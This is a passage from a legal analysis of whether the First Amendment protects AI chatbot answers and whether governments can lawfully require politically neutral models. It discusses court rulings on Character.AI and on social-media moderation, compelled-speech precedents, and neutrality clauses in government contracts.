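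That headline overstates the ruling. Conway left the question open early in the case, before the parties had produced evidence, and one district judge's order does not bind other courts. Tech Justice Law, the group that brought Garcia's suit, also read a lot into the ruling, concluding that the outputs are not protected speech because they lack the human intention that expression requires. Conway treated the app as a product only where the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Eric Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*.

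Goldman thinks this line is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and because design is part of a developer's expression. He is equally scathing about the free-speech holding. He argues that stringing words together is speech by definition, and that a court may ask who is speaking but not whether there is speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) says the ruling flew "in the teeth of law and logic". These critics have a point about the word "speech", but their argument does not rebut Salib's, because he can accept that the output is speech and still deny that anyone with rights uttered it.

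The companies' choice of argument may have contributed to the result. By Goldman's reading of the order, they relied on their users' right to receive content, not on their own right to publish it. He suggests they did so because a company that calls itself the publisher of a chatbot's words will find it harder to deny this when somebody sues for defamation. A developer that challenges a neutrality mandate faces the same choice. Claiming the model's answers as its own speech would give it a stronger case against the government, but any later plaintiff could quote that claim against it.

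No appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, although the free-speech group FIRE filed a *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reported that the agreement "in principle" covered several similar suits.

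Navaroli wrote in July 2026 that American courts had still given no definitive guidance on the question. She says OpenAI has also claimed speech rights for its chatbot, in a suit accusing ChatGPT of aiding a mass shooting at a university. That suit was then at an early stage. She reported that a German court had held Google liable in June for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court reasoned that the text came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. The First Amendment does not apply in Germany, but an American court that accepted Salib's premise about intention could reason similarly.

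Two later American rulings, both in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, reached opposite results. On 27 August 2026, a California district court granted the company summary judgment on its claim of First Amendment retaliation. On 25 September, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected the same constitutional claims in a parallel case, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Lee on Constitutional Rights for Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Thomas Lee, the Fordham law professor whose essay the post summarises, describes the speech at issue as the company's public campaign to control how the Pentagon used its product. Lee thinks the First Amendment does not protect such a campaign by a classified contractor. If he has described the dispute correctly, it concerns a company's speech about its models and gives little guidance on whether the models' answers are protected.

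### Model constitutions and system prompts

A developer's written instructions to its model have human authors even if the model's answers do not. In January 2026, Anthropic announced that it would train Claude on an 84-page document it calls a constitution, which is meant to instil "good judgment" and "ethical character" (Sibarium, 2026, *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*). Joe Carlsmith, who helped write it, gave a talk at Yale Law School about writing such documents and published it as *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026).

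Salib's objections do not apply to a text like this. The people who wrote it chose what to say and know what they said, so it would pass even the speech-certainty test. A published constitution also has human readers, including customers and critics. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier and McMullan, 2026) calls documents that encode a model's values the "highest-leverage point" for aligning it and argues that regulating their contents runs into the First Amendment. If these documents have that much influence on a model, regulators will be tempted to regulate the part of the system where the developer's First Amendment claim is strongest.

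Whether a system prompt counts as protected speech is harder to decide. By publishing a prompt, such as Grok's, a company tells the public how it wants its chatbot to behave. An unpublished prompt is addressed only to the model, so a court might treat it as a machine setting written in English. But people still wrote it, and an instruction such as "do not take sides on abortion" reflects a decision about how to treat a contested subject.

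The ratings people give sample answers during post-training are even harder to classify. Salib accepts that a rating might express the rater's opinion of an idea. But he leans towards seeing it as quality control, like a factory worker rejecting a faulty brake shoe, because he worries that otherwise many harmless regulations would face First Amendment challenges. The comparison suits a rater who marks down an answer for bad arithmetic, but one who marks down an answer on gun control for being one-sided is acting more like an editor.

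Each step from the model's constitution to the ratings to the finished answer weakens the claim that a particular person is speaking. This does not mean a government may freely regulate the answers, because a rule about answers can force a company to rewrite the instructions that produce them. The company could then argue that the rule indirectly burdens its own writing.

### Why political answers may be the easiest to protect

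Salib wants to allow safety laws, such as a rule against giving instructions for chemical weapons. His arguments support a neutrality mandate less well. OpenAI's staff may have no interest in rootworms, but developers write guidelines on abortion, immigration and elections. The developer's claim to be speaking is therefore strongest for the answers that a neutrality mandate regulates.

Salib also says that making an LLM convey its developer's own message would be extremely difficult and a strange thing to attempt. The altered system prompt behind Grok's "white genocide" replies showed that it is technically easier than he thought, at least for one crude message. Some developers also do want to convey a worldview, and Fentonmiller gives the example of Truthly, a chatbot that openly advertises its Catholic outlook. A law that made Truthly treat Catholic teaching on abortion as one opinion among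 several would change the answers its developer cares about most, even if, as Salib could reply, it still answers questions on which the Church has no position.

The developer's claim is weaker if the model picked up its lean from the training text and nobody at the company wanted it. A challenger would then depend more on users' rights as listeners, which Salib thinks are fairly weak. His main authority is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government would not let into the country. The Supreme Court accepted that the academics had a First Amendment interest but upheld the exclusion because the government had a legitimate reason. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), the Court was similarly lenient towards a rule that stopped journalists from interviewing particular prisoners face to face.

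Defenders of listeners' rights can cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Court struck down a rule that made Americans sign up before they could receive "communist political propaganda" by mail from abroad. Salib attributes the result to the fact that the rule made dissidents identify themselves. This is a fair reading, but the case also shows that the government can lose when it interferes with political material whose foreign authors have no rights of their own.

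Even Salib doubts that his lenient test should cover political viewpoints. *Kleindienst* upheld a rule aimed at one ideology, but he concedes that immigration and national security may explain the result. He thinks it is especially harmful to "systematically warp" the speech available to listeners "in service of political orthodoxy", and he advises lawmakers to regulate factual accuracy rather than opinion. By that standard, a truth-seeking requirement that covers only provably false statements would probably be constitutional, but a ban on ideological answers would be vulnerable to challenge.

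Salib's alternative is to treat models as tools for speaking, which would trigger intermediate scrutiny. A neutrality mandate might still fail that test. In *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), the Supreme Court let a city restrict where adult cinemas could operate because the city's aim was to prevent crime, regardless of the films' ideas. A government that wants neutral chatbots is concerned with the ideas themselves. It could argue that it wants to prevent manipulation of users, which is a stronger argument if a company hides a political aim. But if the only harm is that people may come to agree with a chatbot's opinion, the government is still regulating persuasion.

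A court could also accept the product theory, follow Conway's order in *Garcia* completely, and still find that a neutrality mandate regulates expression. The order distinguishes defects in an app from the ideas within it, and a complaint about political slant is about ideas.

### One sentence of a constitution

Suppose a developer's published constitution says, "On political questions, the model may say which argument it finds stronger." A new law makes the company replace that sentence with "On political questions, the model must not favour any position." The law burdens the company's own speech. The company's staff wrote the original sentence, and the company must now publish, as its own principle, a sentence it disagrees with. This is compelled speech even if none of the model's answers are protected.

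The government's best reply is that the document is a component of the model, since the company trains the model on it, and that changing a sentence is therefore like changing a part in a machine. That may justify some regulation of how the company trains the model, but it does not justify requiring the company to publish the government's wording to its readers. The reply would be stronger if the sentence existed only in an internal training file.

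A carefully drafted law would leave the document alone and require that the model not favour any position. The company could keep publishing its sentence, but its model could no longer legally do what the sentence permits. To defeat this law, the company would have to show that the model's answers are the company's own speech, or that users have a right to receive them.

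## Laws that would require every AI developer to be neutral

A state law requiring every AI model to be neutral would be the hardest kind of mandate to defend, because a developer could avoid it only by leaving the state, whereas a vendor can turn down a government contract. Florida and Texas passed similar laws for social media in 2021. In the litigation over those laws, *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected ideological balance as a reason for regulating private speech. They did not rule on AI models, and some of the questions they left open matter more for chatbots than for news feeds.

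### The Florida and Texas laws

Officials in both states accused large platforms of a liberal bias. Texas barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly users from "censoring" a post because of its viewpoint. Censoring included removing the post, showing it to fewer people and cutting off its advertising revenue. The wording was neutral between parties. The state's lawyer told the Supreme Court that a platform could delete every post about Al-Qaeda, but could not delete only the posts that supported the group.

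Florida's broader law applied to companies with annual revenue over $100 million or more than 100 million monthly users. These companies could not ban political candidates, push down posts by or about them, or act against a "journalistic enterprise" because of what it published, and they had to apply their own rules consistently. The law's definition of a social media platform covers almost any system that gives many users access to a server, so it might include chatbots, although most of the law's duties concern users' posts. The Texas definition would exclude most chatbots because it covers only services whose users mainly post for each other.

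NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, two trade associations whose members include Facebook and YouTube, sued Florida and Texas. District judges blocked both states' laws. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, mostly agreed with the Florida judge. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, reversed the Texas judge's decision. It held that moderating content is not speech and that, even if it were, Texas could regulate it to protect a diversity of ideas.

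### What the Supreme Court decided

All nine justices voted to set aside both appeals rulings, but for a procedural reason. NetChoice had brought *facial challenges*, which ask a court to strike down a whole law rather than block its application to one company. In a First Amendment case, the challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The lower courts had considered little besides Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Nobody had determined whether the laws also covered direct messages, Gmail or Uber, where a company may not be expressing anything.

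Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, then explained how the First Amendment applies to the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. The platforms write standards that describe what they disfavour and build algorithms to apply those standards. Selecting and ordering other people's posts this way is expression, as it is when a newspaper editor chooses opinion pieces. A platform keeps its protection even if it accepts nearly everything, or if no reader would mistake a user's post for the company's own view.

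Kagan also rejected Texas's reason for the law, correcting the mix of viewpoints on the platforms. She wrote that it is "no job for government" to decide the right balance of private expression or to "un-bias" what it thinks is biased. In her view, this aim fails even intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression. Texas had called its law a ban on viewpoint discrimination. Kagan replied that the Court uses this phrase for what governments may not do, whereas Texas was using it to stop private companies from choosing which views to convey.

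This reasoning is a serious problem for a neutrality mandate because it rules out the law's purpose. A legislature can redraft a statute to cover fewer companies or impose smaller fines, but it cannot easily deny that a law requiring neutral chatbots is meant to make chatbots less biased.

Some commentators already apply Kagan's words to AI. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) quotes them against the FTC's proposal on steering. The principle probably carries over, but *Moody* was about collections of posts that people had written. There is also some doubt about how far this part of the opinion binds lower courts. Justice Clarence Thomas called it unnecessary to the decision, and Justice Samuel Alito wrote that only the holding on facial challenges was binding. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined other parts of Kagan's opinion but not this one, because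 she did not want to preview a ruling on an undeveloped record.

### Feeds and models that follow the user

Kagan limited her analysis to feeds that apply a company's own standards. In a footnote, she excluded algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online" and give people whatever they seem to want.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, explained in a concurrence why this might matter. Suppose people at a platform decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them. The algorithm carries out their decision, so the First Amendment protects that decision even if nobody checks each deletion. Barrett was less sure about an owner who tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets an LLM decide what is hateful, because then perhaps no human has chosen to exclude a particular view.

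Barrett's examples suggest that a chatbot developer's protection would depend on whether it deliberately shapes the chatbot's political answers. A company that tells its model to present both sides of the abortion debate but to reject Holocaust denial has made the kind of choice she would protect. A company that tells its model only to be helpful, and accepts whatever political answers it gives, has a weaker claim. A model that agrees with each user's politics would resemble the feeds in Kagan's footnote. Oddly, a developer that deliberately gives its model a political slant may therefore have more protection from a neutrality law than one whose model acquired its slant by accident.

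Barrett also wondered whether a platform could claim protection if its executives overseas set its policies, since foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights. If a state applied a neutrality law to Alibaba's Qwen models, Alibaba might have no claim, but an American company that offered Qwen to customers might, as might Americans who used it.

Alito, joined by Thomas and Justice Neil Gorsuch, was more sceptical of the platforms. He would generally require a company that objects to carrying someone else's speech to show that:

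- it exercises editorial discretion over what it presents
- the collection as a whole expresses "some sort of collective point"
- the speech it must carry affects its own message

Alito noted that many of the biggest platforms are starting to moderate with AI, whose decisions even its programmers often cannot explain, and he asked whether such decisions are as expressive as a person's. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot would have trouble meeting the second requirement, since the chatbot's answers about tax forms, recipes and tariffs do not express a collective point. The developer could reply that its answers on political questions do follow a common approach. However, only three justices endorsed this test, and Alito designed it for companies that carry other people's speech.

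### What happened after the Supreme Court's ruling

The Fifth Circuit sent the Texas case back to the district court to establish which activities the law covers, as Law360 reported in *5th Circuit Remands For Lower Court Review Of Social Media Moderation Law* (2024). Calvert (2024), in *Rebuked by the Supreme Court, Fifth Circuit Now Is Making Life Rough*, warned that the platforms' victory might lead only to a longer and harder fight. In April 2025, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2025) also relied on *Moody*'s rule for facial challenges to lift an injunction against a Mississippi law on children's use of social media, because the district judge had not analysed the facts in enough detail.

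The Florida case went back to Judge Robert Hinkle, who had first blocked the law in 2021. In May 2025 he refused to dismiss the case and found that the law covers more than social media in the ordinary sense. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 18 June, he refused to let either side win without a trial. He was satisfied that many applications of the law were unconstitutional, but the associations still had to show how these compared with the legitimate ones, and the law's breadth made this harder.

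The associations had also brought a claim limited to websites that curate their users' posts, but Hinkle treated it as partly facial too because it covered a whole class of companies. Barrett had advised companies that want to protect a particular service to challenge the law as it applies to that service. An AI company that wants a quick ruling on its own chatbot would be wise to follow her advice.

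Hinkle was much firmer that the First Amendment applies. Florida argued that algorithms choose what users see without human involvement. Hinkle answered that people write the standards and build the algorithms that apply them. He held that the First Amendment covers what he called *mixed curation*, in which human judgment drives some choices and algorithms or AI drive the rest. In his view, the technology matters later, when a court decides whether the government has justified its rule. If other courts agree, a company's use of AI may weaken its challenge to a regulation but will not end the challenge at the outset.

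Hinkle also called the Florida law viewpoint-based. He relied on the governor's signing statement and numerous remarks by legislators, which showed that they wanted to curb the platforms' "purported liberal bias". A legislator who promotes a neutral-AI bill as a cure for "woke" chatbots would give challengers the same kind of evidence, even if the bill mentions no ideology.

*Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the case went to a bench trial, in which a judge decides without a jury. *Tech law fight continues into 2026*, from Washington County News, gave the start date as 8 September. When Hinkle issued his June order, the parties were still complying with the parts of the 2021 injunction that the Eleventh Circuit had approved. The law's main limits on moderation had therefore not taken effect five years after Florida passed it.

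### The compelled-speech cases

Kagan relied on cases in which the government had ordered people or companies to carry a message. The broader doctrine goes back to *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), in which the Court held that a state could not make schoolchildren salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. The Court said that no official may prescribe what is "orthodox in politics". A challenger to a neutrality law also needs the later cases that Kagan used, because *Barnette* protects people from having to profess a belief and a neutrality law usually requires a model to withhold an opinion.

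*Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) extended the protection against compelled speech to newspaper editors. A Florida law gave political candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that attacked their record. The law applied to candidates of every party, but the Supreme Court struck it down because it forced editors to print what they would otherwise have left out. The Court did so despite some sympathy with the complaint that a few media empires could manipulate public opinion. Legislators would be making much the same argument if they defended a neutrality mandate by saying that a handful of AI companies will shape what voters think.

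In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (*PG&E*, 1986), the Court protected a company outside the press. A private California utility put a newsletter with its views on energy policy in its billing envelopes, and the state ordered it to include a consumer group's material too. The Court held that the state could not make the company carry speech it disagreed with just to offer customers a greater variety of views.

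Under *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), a speaker does not need a clear message to receive First Amendment protection. The organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade admitted nearly everyone but excluded a gay and lesbian group, and the Court unanimously held that Massachusetts could not make them include it. It was enough that they wanted to leave out a few messages. This helps an AI developer, whose model will discuss almost any subject and whose staff have no shared opinion on most of them.

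*303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) is the closest case to the way people use a chatbot because it was about speech made to order. A Colorado web designer wanted to make wedding websites, but not for same-sex couples. The Court held 6–3 that the state could not use its anti-discrimination law to make her create sites for same-sex couples, because the websites would be her speech even though each told a customer's story. A developer could argue that an answer written at a user's request can likewise be the developer's speech. But the designer planned to create each site herself, and Colorado had agreed that her work was expressive. A state defending a neutrality law would dispute both points for an LLM.

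A law can demand neutrality by forbidding a model to favour one side or by requiring it to present the other. These requirements overlap in practice. If a user asks whether a tax cut was wise, a model that may not favour either view must add the opposing case or decline to answer.

### The precedents a state would cite

The closest Supreme Court precedent supporting a state neutrality mandate is *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). The Court upheld the fairness doctrine, a federal rule that required radio and television stations to cover public issues and give each side fair coverage. But the Court reasoned that radio frequencies are scarce and that the government, which decides who may use them, can make licence holders share them. It later declined to apply this reasoning to cable television and the internet, and federal regulators abandoned the doctrine in 1987.

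AI companies also depend on scarce resources, especially advanced chips, and only a few companies can afford to train the best models. But chatbots don't interfere with one another, so no government has to ration the right to offer one. A user who dislikes one model can try another. If high entry costs were enough to justify a mandate, Florida should have won *Tornillo*, since few people could afford to start a rival newspaper. Jackson cited *Red Lion* in *Moody* for the general point that differences between media can justify different First Amendment standards. That leaves some room for a new argument about AI, but the state would have to show what is special about the technology.

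*Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* upheld a rule that made cable companies carry local television stations. The Court decided in 1994 that the rule burdened the companies' editorial discretion, and in 1997 that the burden was justified. Texas cited *Turner* to defend its law. Kagan replied that the rule was meant to save local broadcasting for households without cable, a purpose unrelated to what the stations said. Alito emphasised that the Court had also accepted a broader interest in spreading information from many sources. *Turner* might therefore support a law that made phone manufacturers let customers choose between chatbots, but it gives little support to a law about what the chatbots say.

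In two other cases, the Court allowed governments to make unwilling hosts accept speakers. *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980) upheld a California rule that let members of the public hand out leaflets in a shopping mall. *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) upheld a federal law that required law schools to admit military recruiters. Kagan explained that neither the mall nor the schools were expressing anything by hosting these visitors. A state might rely on these cases to stop a cloud company from turning away a developer because of its model's politics, since renting out servers is not obviously expressive. But Kagan added that an organisation can be expressive in one activity and not in another, and that the Court could not have decided *FAIR* on the same ground if the law had affected classes. Having a chatbot answer a political question is more like teaching a class than hosting a recruiter.

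*Common carriage* is the old duty of certain businesses, such as railways and telephone companies, to serve everyone who asks. Justice Thomas urged the lower courts to consider it in the NetChoice cases, and Justice Alito criticized the majority for not addressing it seriously. A state could argue that a few AI models are becoming as necessary as telephones.

Even if a court accepted this argument, the duty would cover only whom a company serves. It could justify barring a developer from refusing accounts to Republicans or charging them more. A telephone company does not write its callers' conversations, so its duty to connect every call provides no standard for how a model should answer a question about immigration.

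### Carrying posts and composing answers

The state's best precedents are harder to apply to AI models than to social media platforms, because a model composes its own answers, while a platform mostly carries posts that other people wrote. *PruneYard*, *FAIR* and common carriage all involve an outsider, such as a leafleter, recruiter or caller, who wants access to someone else's property or network. Texas could similarly say that it was protecting its residents' posts on social media. But a chatbot that criticises a tax cut has not removed anyone's post supporting the cut.

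A neutrality law would also change the words a company's own product presents to the public. Readers are more likely to attribute those words to the company than to attribute a stranger's post to Facebook. The Congressional Research Service notes that the First Amendment can protect both the speech a business creates and its choices about other people's speech. A developer that can show its model's answers are its own speech therefore does not need to compare itself to an editor choosing other people's speech.

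The difference also creates a problem for developers. In the newspaper and parade cases, people both created the messages and chose among them. If a court accepted Salib's view that nobody with First Amendment rights speaks through a chatbot, the developer could not rely on *Tornillo* or *Hurley*. Kagan wrote that an order to host someone else's views raises a First Amendment issue only if the host is engaged in expression that the order would alter or disrupt.

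On political questions, the comparison with platforms probably still favours the developer. A state that stresses that a model's answers have no human author has to explain why the developer's political guidelines, which people wrote, deserve less protection than Facebook's standards. Kagan protected the "editorial judgments influencing" a feed, and Hinkle pointed out that she did not require those judgments to fully determine its content. Post-training guidelines similarly influence a model's answers, though how much varies between companies. The analogy is closest when a chatbot searches the web and selects which articles to show, much as a platform selects what appears in a feed.

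### Whether any interest could justify a mandate

If the First Amendment protects a model's answers, a neutrality statute is content-based, and the state must show that it serves a compelling interest. The state would need an interest other than the most natural one, a better balance of opinion, because *Moody* rules that out.

A general ban on favouring a viewpoint would probably fail strict scrutiny. The government could argue that the ban prevents the manipulation of users, but it would also cover companies that are open about their slant. Requiring companies to disclose their slant would be a less restrictive remedy.

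Another possible interest is protecting elections. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Court upheld a ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place, one of the few content-based speech rules to survive strict scrutiny. That ban covered a small area on election day and was meant to prevent voter intimidation. A state could perhaps use similar reasoning to stop chatbots from giving false polling times. A year-round rule on how a model compares two parties' economic policies would be much harder to justify.

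A state could also cite the needs of children to defend a neutrality law. In October 2026, a federal appeals court let Florida enforce a ban on social media accounts for children under 14. The court said the law probably restricts speech in a "content-neutral manner", according to The Free Speech Center's *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law that targets social* (2026). That law limits who may have an account, regardless of the content of posts. A rule that chatbots must give teenagers balanced answers about gun control would depend on the content of the answers, so the Florida ruling would do little to support it.

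The best argument for a mandate may be market concentration. If most people get their political information from three or four models that lean the same way, those models could influence public opinion more than any newspaper does. Kagan accepted that the public should have access to a wide range of views and named competition law as one way to protect that access. But she also repeated an older rule that the government may not restrict some speakers to make others relatively louder. A legislature worried about concentration can make it easier for new developers to compete, or fund a public model, without controlling how any developer's model answers.

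Even if the state had a compelling interest, it would struggle to tailor the law to it. A ban on political slant would cover Truthly, the openly Catholic chatbot, along with a party's own campaign assistant and a tool that helps novelists write partisan characters. The ban would not cover newspapers, podcasts and talk radio, which can cause the same harm. The legislature could exempt models that disclose their slant and answers that users ask to be one-sided. The law would then mostly affect companies that conceal a slant, and it would more closely resemble a consumer-protection rule.

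A neutrality law meant to give people a wider range of views might narrow it instead, because a model could comply by refusing to discuss politics. The Al-Qaeda example from the *Moody* argument shows the same problem with the Texas law, since a platform could comply by deleting every post on a subject.

### An audit instead of a ban

The Trump America AI Act, a federal bill, would avoid some of these problems because it calls for yearly audits and does not directly prohibit slanted answers. The audits would look for two things that the First Amendment treats differently.

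One such law could prohibit discrimination by political affiliation. If a bank's AI system rejects loan applicants because they are Democrats, the bank has treated them worse, and a law against this regulates the bank's conduct. The law would apply even if the system never expressed a political opinion. A court would probably treat it like other anti-discrimination laws, as long as it did not force anyone to create a message.

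An audit for viewpoint discrimination is more vulnerable. Like the Texas law, the bill takes a term normally used to limit governments and applies it to private companies. If a poor result has no consequences, the developer's main burden is the cost of the audit and any report it must publish. But if a regulator can fine the company or make it change the model, the audit becomes a way to enforce neutrality, and the objections in *Moody* apply.

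### A one-sentence statute

Suppose a state enacts a law: "No AI model offered in this state may favour a political viewpoint." A developer's chatbot criticises both parties' immigration policies, but criticises one party's more than the other's. The developer asks a federal court to stop the state from enforcing the law against the chatbot.

The state's only promising defence is that the chatbot's answers are not the speech of anyone with First Amendment rights. The developer would respond with its written guidelines on political questions, its training records and evidence that the guidelines affect the answers. It could add that its users have a right to receive those answers. If the court accepts that protected speech is at stake, the state will almost certainly lose. The law applies only to political answers, its apparent purpose is the one that Kagan rejected, and it would even forbid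 a model to tell a student that Nazism was wrong.

The developer could also ask the court to strike down the whole law. "AI model" includes systems that forecast the weather or detect tumours, and the state might argue that applying the law to these is harmless, as Florida did with services other than news feeds. This argument would be weaker than in *Moody*, because a weather model has no political viewpoint to favour, so the law would not restrict it. Nearly everything the law does restrict is political expression. Still, the narrower challenge would be safer, since the court could decide it without determining how the law applies to every other kind of AI.

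The legislature would have a much better chance in court if it instead barred AI companies from refusing to serve customers because of their political views. This law would protect a conservative who wanted an account, but the chatbot's answers could still contradict their views.

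## Neutrality as a condition of selling to the government

A neutrality requirement that courts would almost certainly strike down as a statute can be lawful as a term in a purchase contract. A regulator decides what a company may say to anyone, while a buyer decides what to spend money on. Buying information requires preferring some content to other content, so an agency that orders a handbook promoting vaccination does not also have to order one opposing it. The government loses this freedom when it uses the contract to control what the vendor says to other people. It may also lose it when it chooses what to buy in order to suppress an opinion, but courts have defined that limit much less clearly.

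### What the government may pay for

The government may choose the viewpoint of its own speech and pay others to deliver its message. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld, 5–4, a health department rule that barred federally funded family planning projects from counselling patients about abortion or referring them for one. Doctors argued that the rule was viewpoint discrimination, but the Court reasoned that the government may pay for one activity without paying for the alternative. The rule covered only the funded project, so a clinic could still advise on abortion and perform abortions if it used other money and kept that work separate. In later decisions, the Court explained *Rust* as a case about government speech.

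*National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) was about a subsidy for artists, whose work few people would mistake for the government's own message. Congress had told the agency to consider "general standards of decency" and respect for Americans' diverse beliefs when judging applications. Four performance artists sued and lost 8–1. The Court noted that the agency only had to consider these standards, and that nobody can award arts grants without judging content. It also said that vague criteria are less of a problem when the government acts "as patron rather than as sovereign". It warned that even a patron may not "aim at the suppression of dangerous ideas", but gave no test for telling a preference from suppression.

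*Finley* makes it hard to challenge Executive Order 14319 for vagueness, even though Trump left "ideological" and "partisan" undefined. A vendor could reply that it risks more than an artist who is denied a grant, because a vendor that misjudges the meaning of "neutral" may owe decommissioning costs and, if it knowingly misdescribed its model, face a False Claims Act suit.

### Where the government's control stops

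The government has less control when it pays for private speech. In *Legal Services Corp. v. Velazquez* (2001), Congress had funded lawyers for poor people with welfare claims but barred those lawyers from arguing that existing welfare law was invalid. The Court struck down the restriction 5–4 because the lawyers spoke for their clients and the restriction distorted their normal role by keeping certain arguments from judges. A vendor might cite *Velazquez* if an agency bought a chatbot to help citizens prepare appeals against its decisions but forbade it to suggest that the agency's policy was unlawful. The case is much less useful to a vendor whose model drafts the agency's press releases.

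In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), the Court held 5–4 that Congress could not constitutionally bar public broadcasters that took federal grants from airing editorials. The condition covered more than the government had paid for. A station that got 1 per cent of its income from the grants could not editorialise even with private money, because it had no way to keep its editorials separate from its subsidised work.

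The leading case on such conditions is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, on condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared this would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help. The Court ruled for the groups 6–2. Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished conditions that define what a programme pays for, which are generally lawful, from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme. A group that adopted the policy to get a grant could not express a different view outside the programme without looking hypocritical.

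Roberts admitted that the line is not always clear, since the government could try to describe any condition as part of the programme. Requiring a vendor to configure an agency's chatbot neutrally would define what the agency is buying, but requiring it to declare neutrality its company-wide policy would resemble the pledge that the Court struck down. Foreign developers may not benefit from the decision, because in 2020 the Court held that the groups' foreign affiliates had no First Amendment rights and that the government could require them to adopt the disputed policy.

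### Contractors' own speech

Two 1996 decisions protect contractors that the government drops because of their speech or politics. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and often criticised the county's commissioners, who ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, the Supreme Court held 7–2 that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation. A court must weigh the contractor's interest in speaking on public matters against the government's interest in running its services well, roughly as it would for a public employee.

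In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, a towing company's owner refused to contribute to the mayor's re-election campaign and supported the mayor's opponent. The city removed the company from its list of towing firms. The Court, again 7–2, held that a city may not make political loyalty a condition of such work unless loyalty is a reasonable requirement for doing it.

A company could rely on *Umbehr* if an agency cancelled its contract because the company's public chatbot had criticised the president, provided the chatbot's answers count as the company's speech. Neither case would help a company that promised an agency a model with certain features and delivered one without them.

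The Court also limited *Umbehr* to people who already had a commercial relationship with the government, and left open whether bidders for new work have the same protection. Federal appeals courts have since disagreed. The Third Circuit denied protection to a bidder with no existing relationship in *McClintock v. Eichelberger* (1999), and the Fifth Circuit granted it in *Oscar Renda Contracting v. City of Lubbock* (2006). A large developer that already sells to several agencies could argue that it has the required relationship, but a start-up bidding for the first time might not be able to. The start-up could instead challenge the contract term under *Alliance for Open Society*, whose reasoning does not depend on an earlier relationship.

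A clause restricting what every AI vendor says in public might face a stricter test than *Umbehr*'s. In *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), the Supreme Court put a heavier burden on the government when it restricts many employees' speech in advance than when it disciplines one employee for something already said. Judge Britt Grant (2026) relied on that decision in *Pernell v. Lamb*, a case about university teaching. The 1995 case was about employees, but courts treat contractors similarly under *Umbehr*.

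### Recent rulings on diversity funding

Courts have been applying these precedents to three orders that Trump signed in January 2025. None of the orders is about AI, but they attack many of the same ideas as Executive Order 14319:

- Executive Order 14151 told agencies to end "equity-related" grants and contracts.
- Executive Order 14168 barred the use of federal funds to promote "gender ideology".
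- Executive Order 14173 required every federal contractor and grant recipient to certify that it runs no DEI programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. It also made compliance with that law material to payment under the False Claims Act.

The government won the main appeal on the first and third orders on 6 February 2026, when the Fourth Circuit lifted a nationwide injunction against parts of both. The city of Baltimore, an association of university professors and an association of diversity officers had obtained the injunction from a district judge. In *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump*, Chief Judge Albert Diaz (2026) reasoned that Executive Order 14151 only told the president's subordinates what to fund, and only "to the maximum extent allowed by law". Citing *Finley*, he held that the phrase "equity-related" was not unconstitutionally vague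 in that setting.

Diaz upheld the certification because nobody has a First Amendment right to run programmes that break anti-discrimination law. The challengers suspected that the administration considered all DEI illegal. Diaz answered that the order's text did not say so, and that a recipient could contest such a reading if the government tried to enforce it. It gave him "some pause" that the certification covers all of a recipient's programmes, including those without federal money. In 2025 a federal judge in Chicago had blocked the Labor Department from enforcing the certification in *Chicago Women in Trades v. Trump*, partly because the government would not explain which DEI programmes it considered illegal.

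Diaz stressed that he was rejecting only a facial challenge. In a separate concurrence, he wrote that the evidence suggested "a more sinister story", in which officials had ended important programmes on the basis of keywords.

Challengers did better when they contested particular decisions. *Thakur v. Trump*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 26 May 2026, concerned University of California researchers who had lost grants from three agencies. The court left in place the part of an injunction that reinstated grants the agencies had ended because of DEI. The agencies had picked out these grants regardless of which programme funded them, and solely because the recipients seemed to express views in favour of DEI or environmental justice. The court held that this was probably an attempt to suppress those views. It reversed the part covering grants ended by form letter without a specific explanation,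 because the district court probably had no jurisdiction over what was essentially a contract claim.

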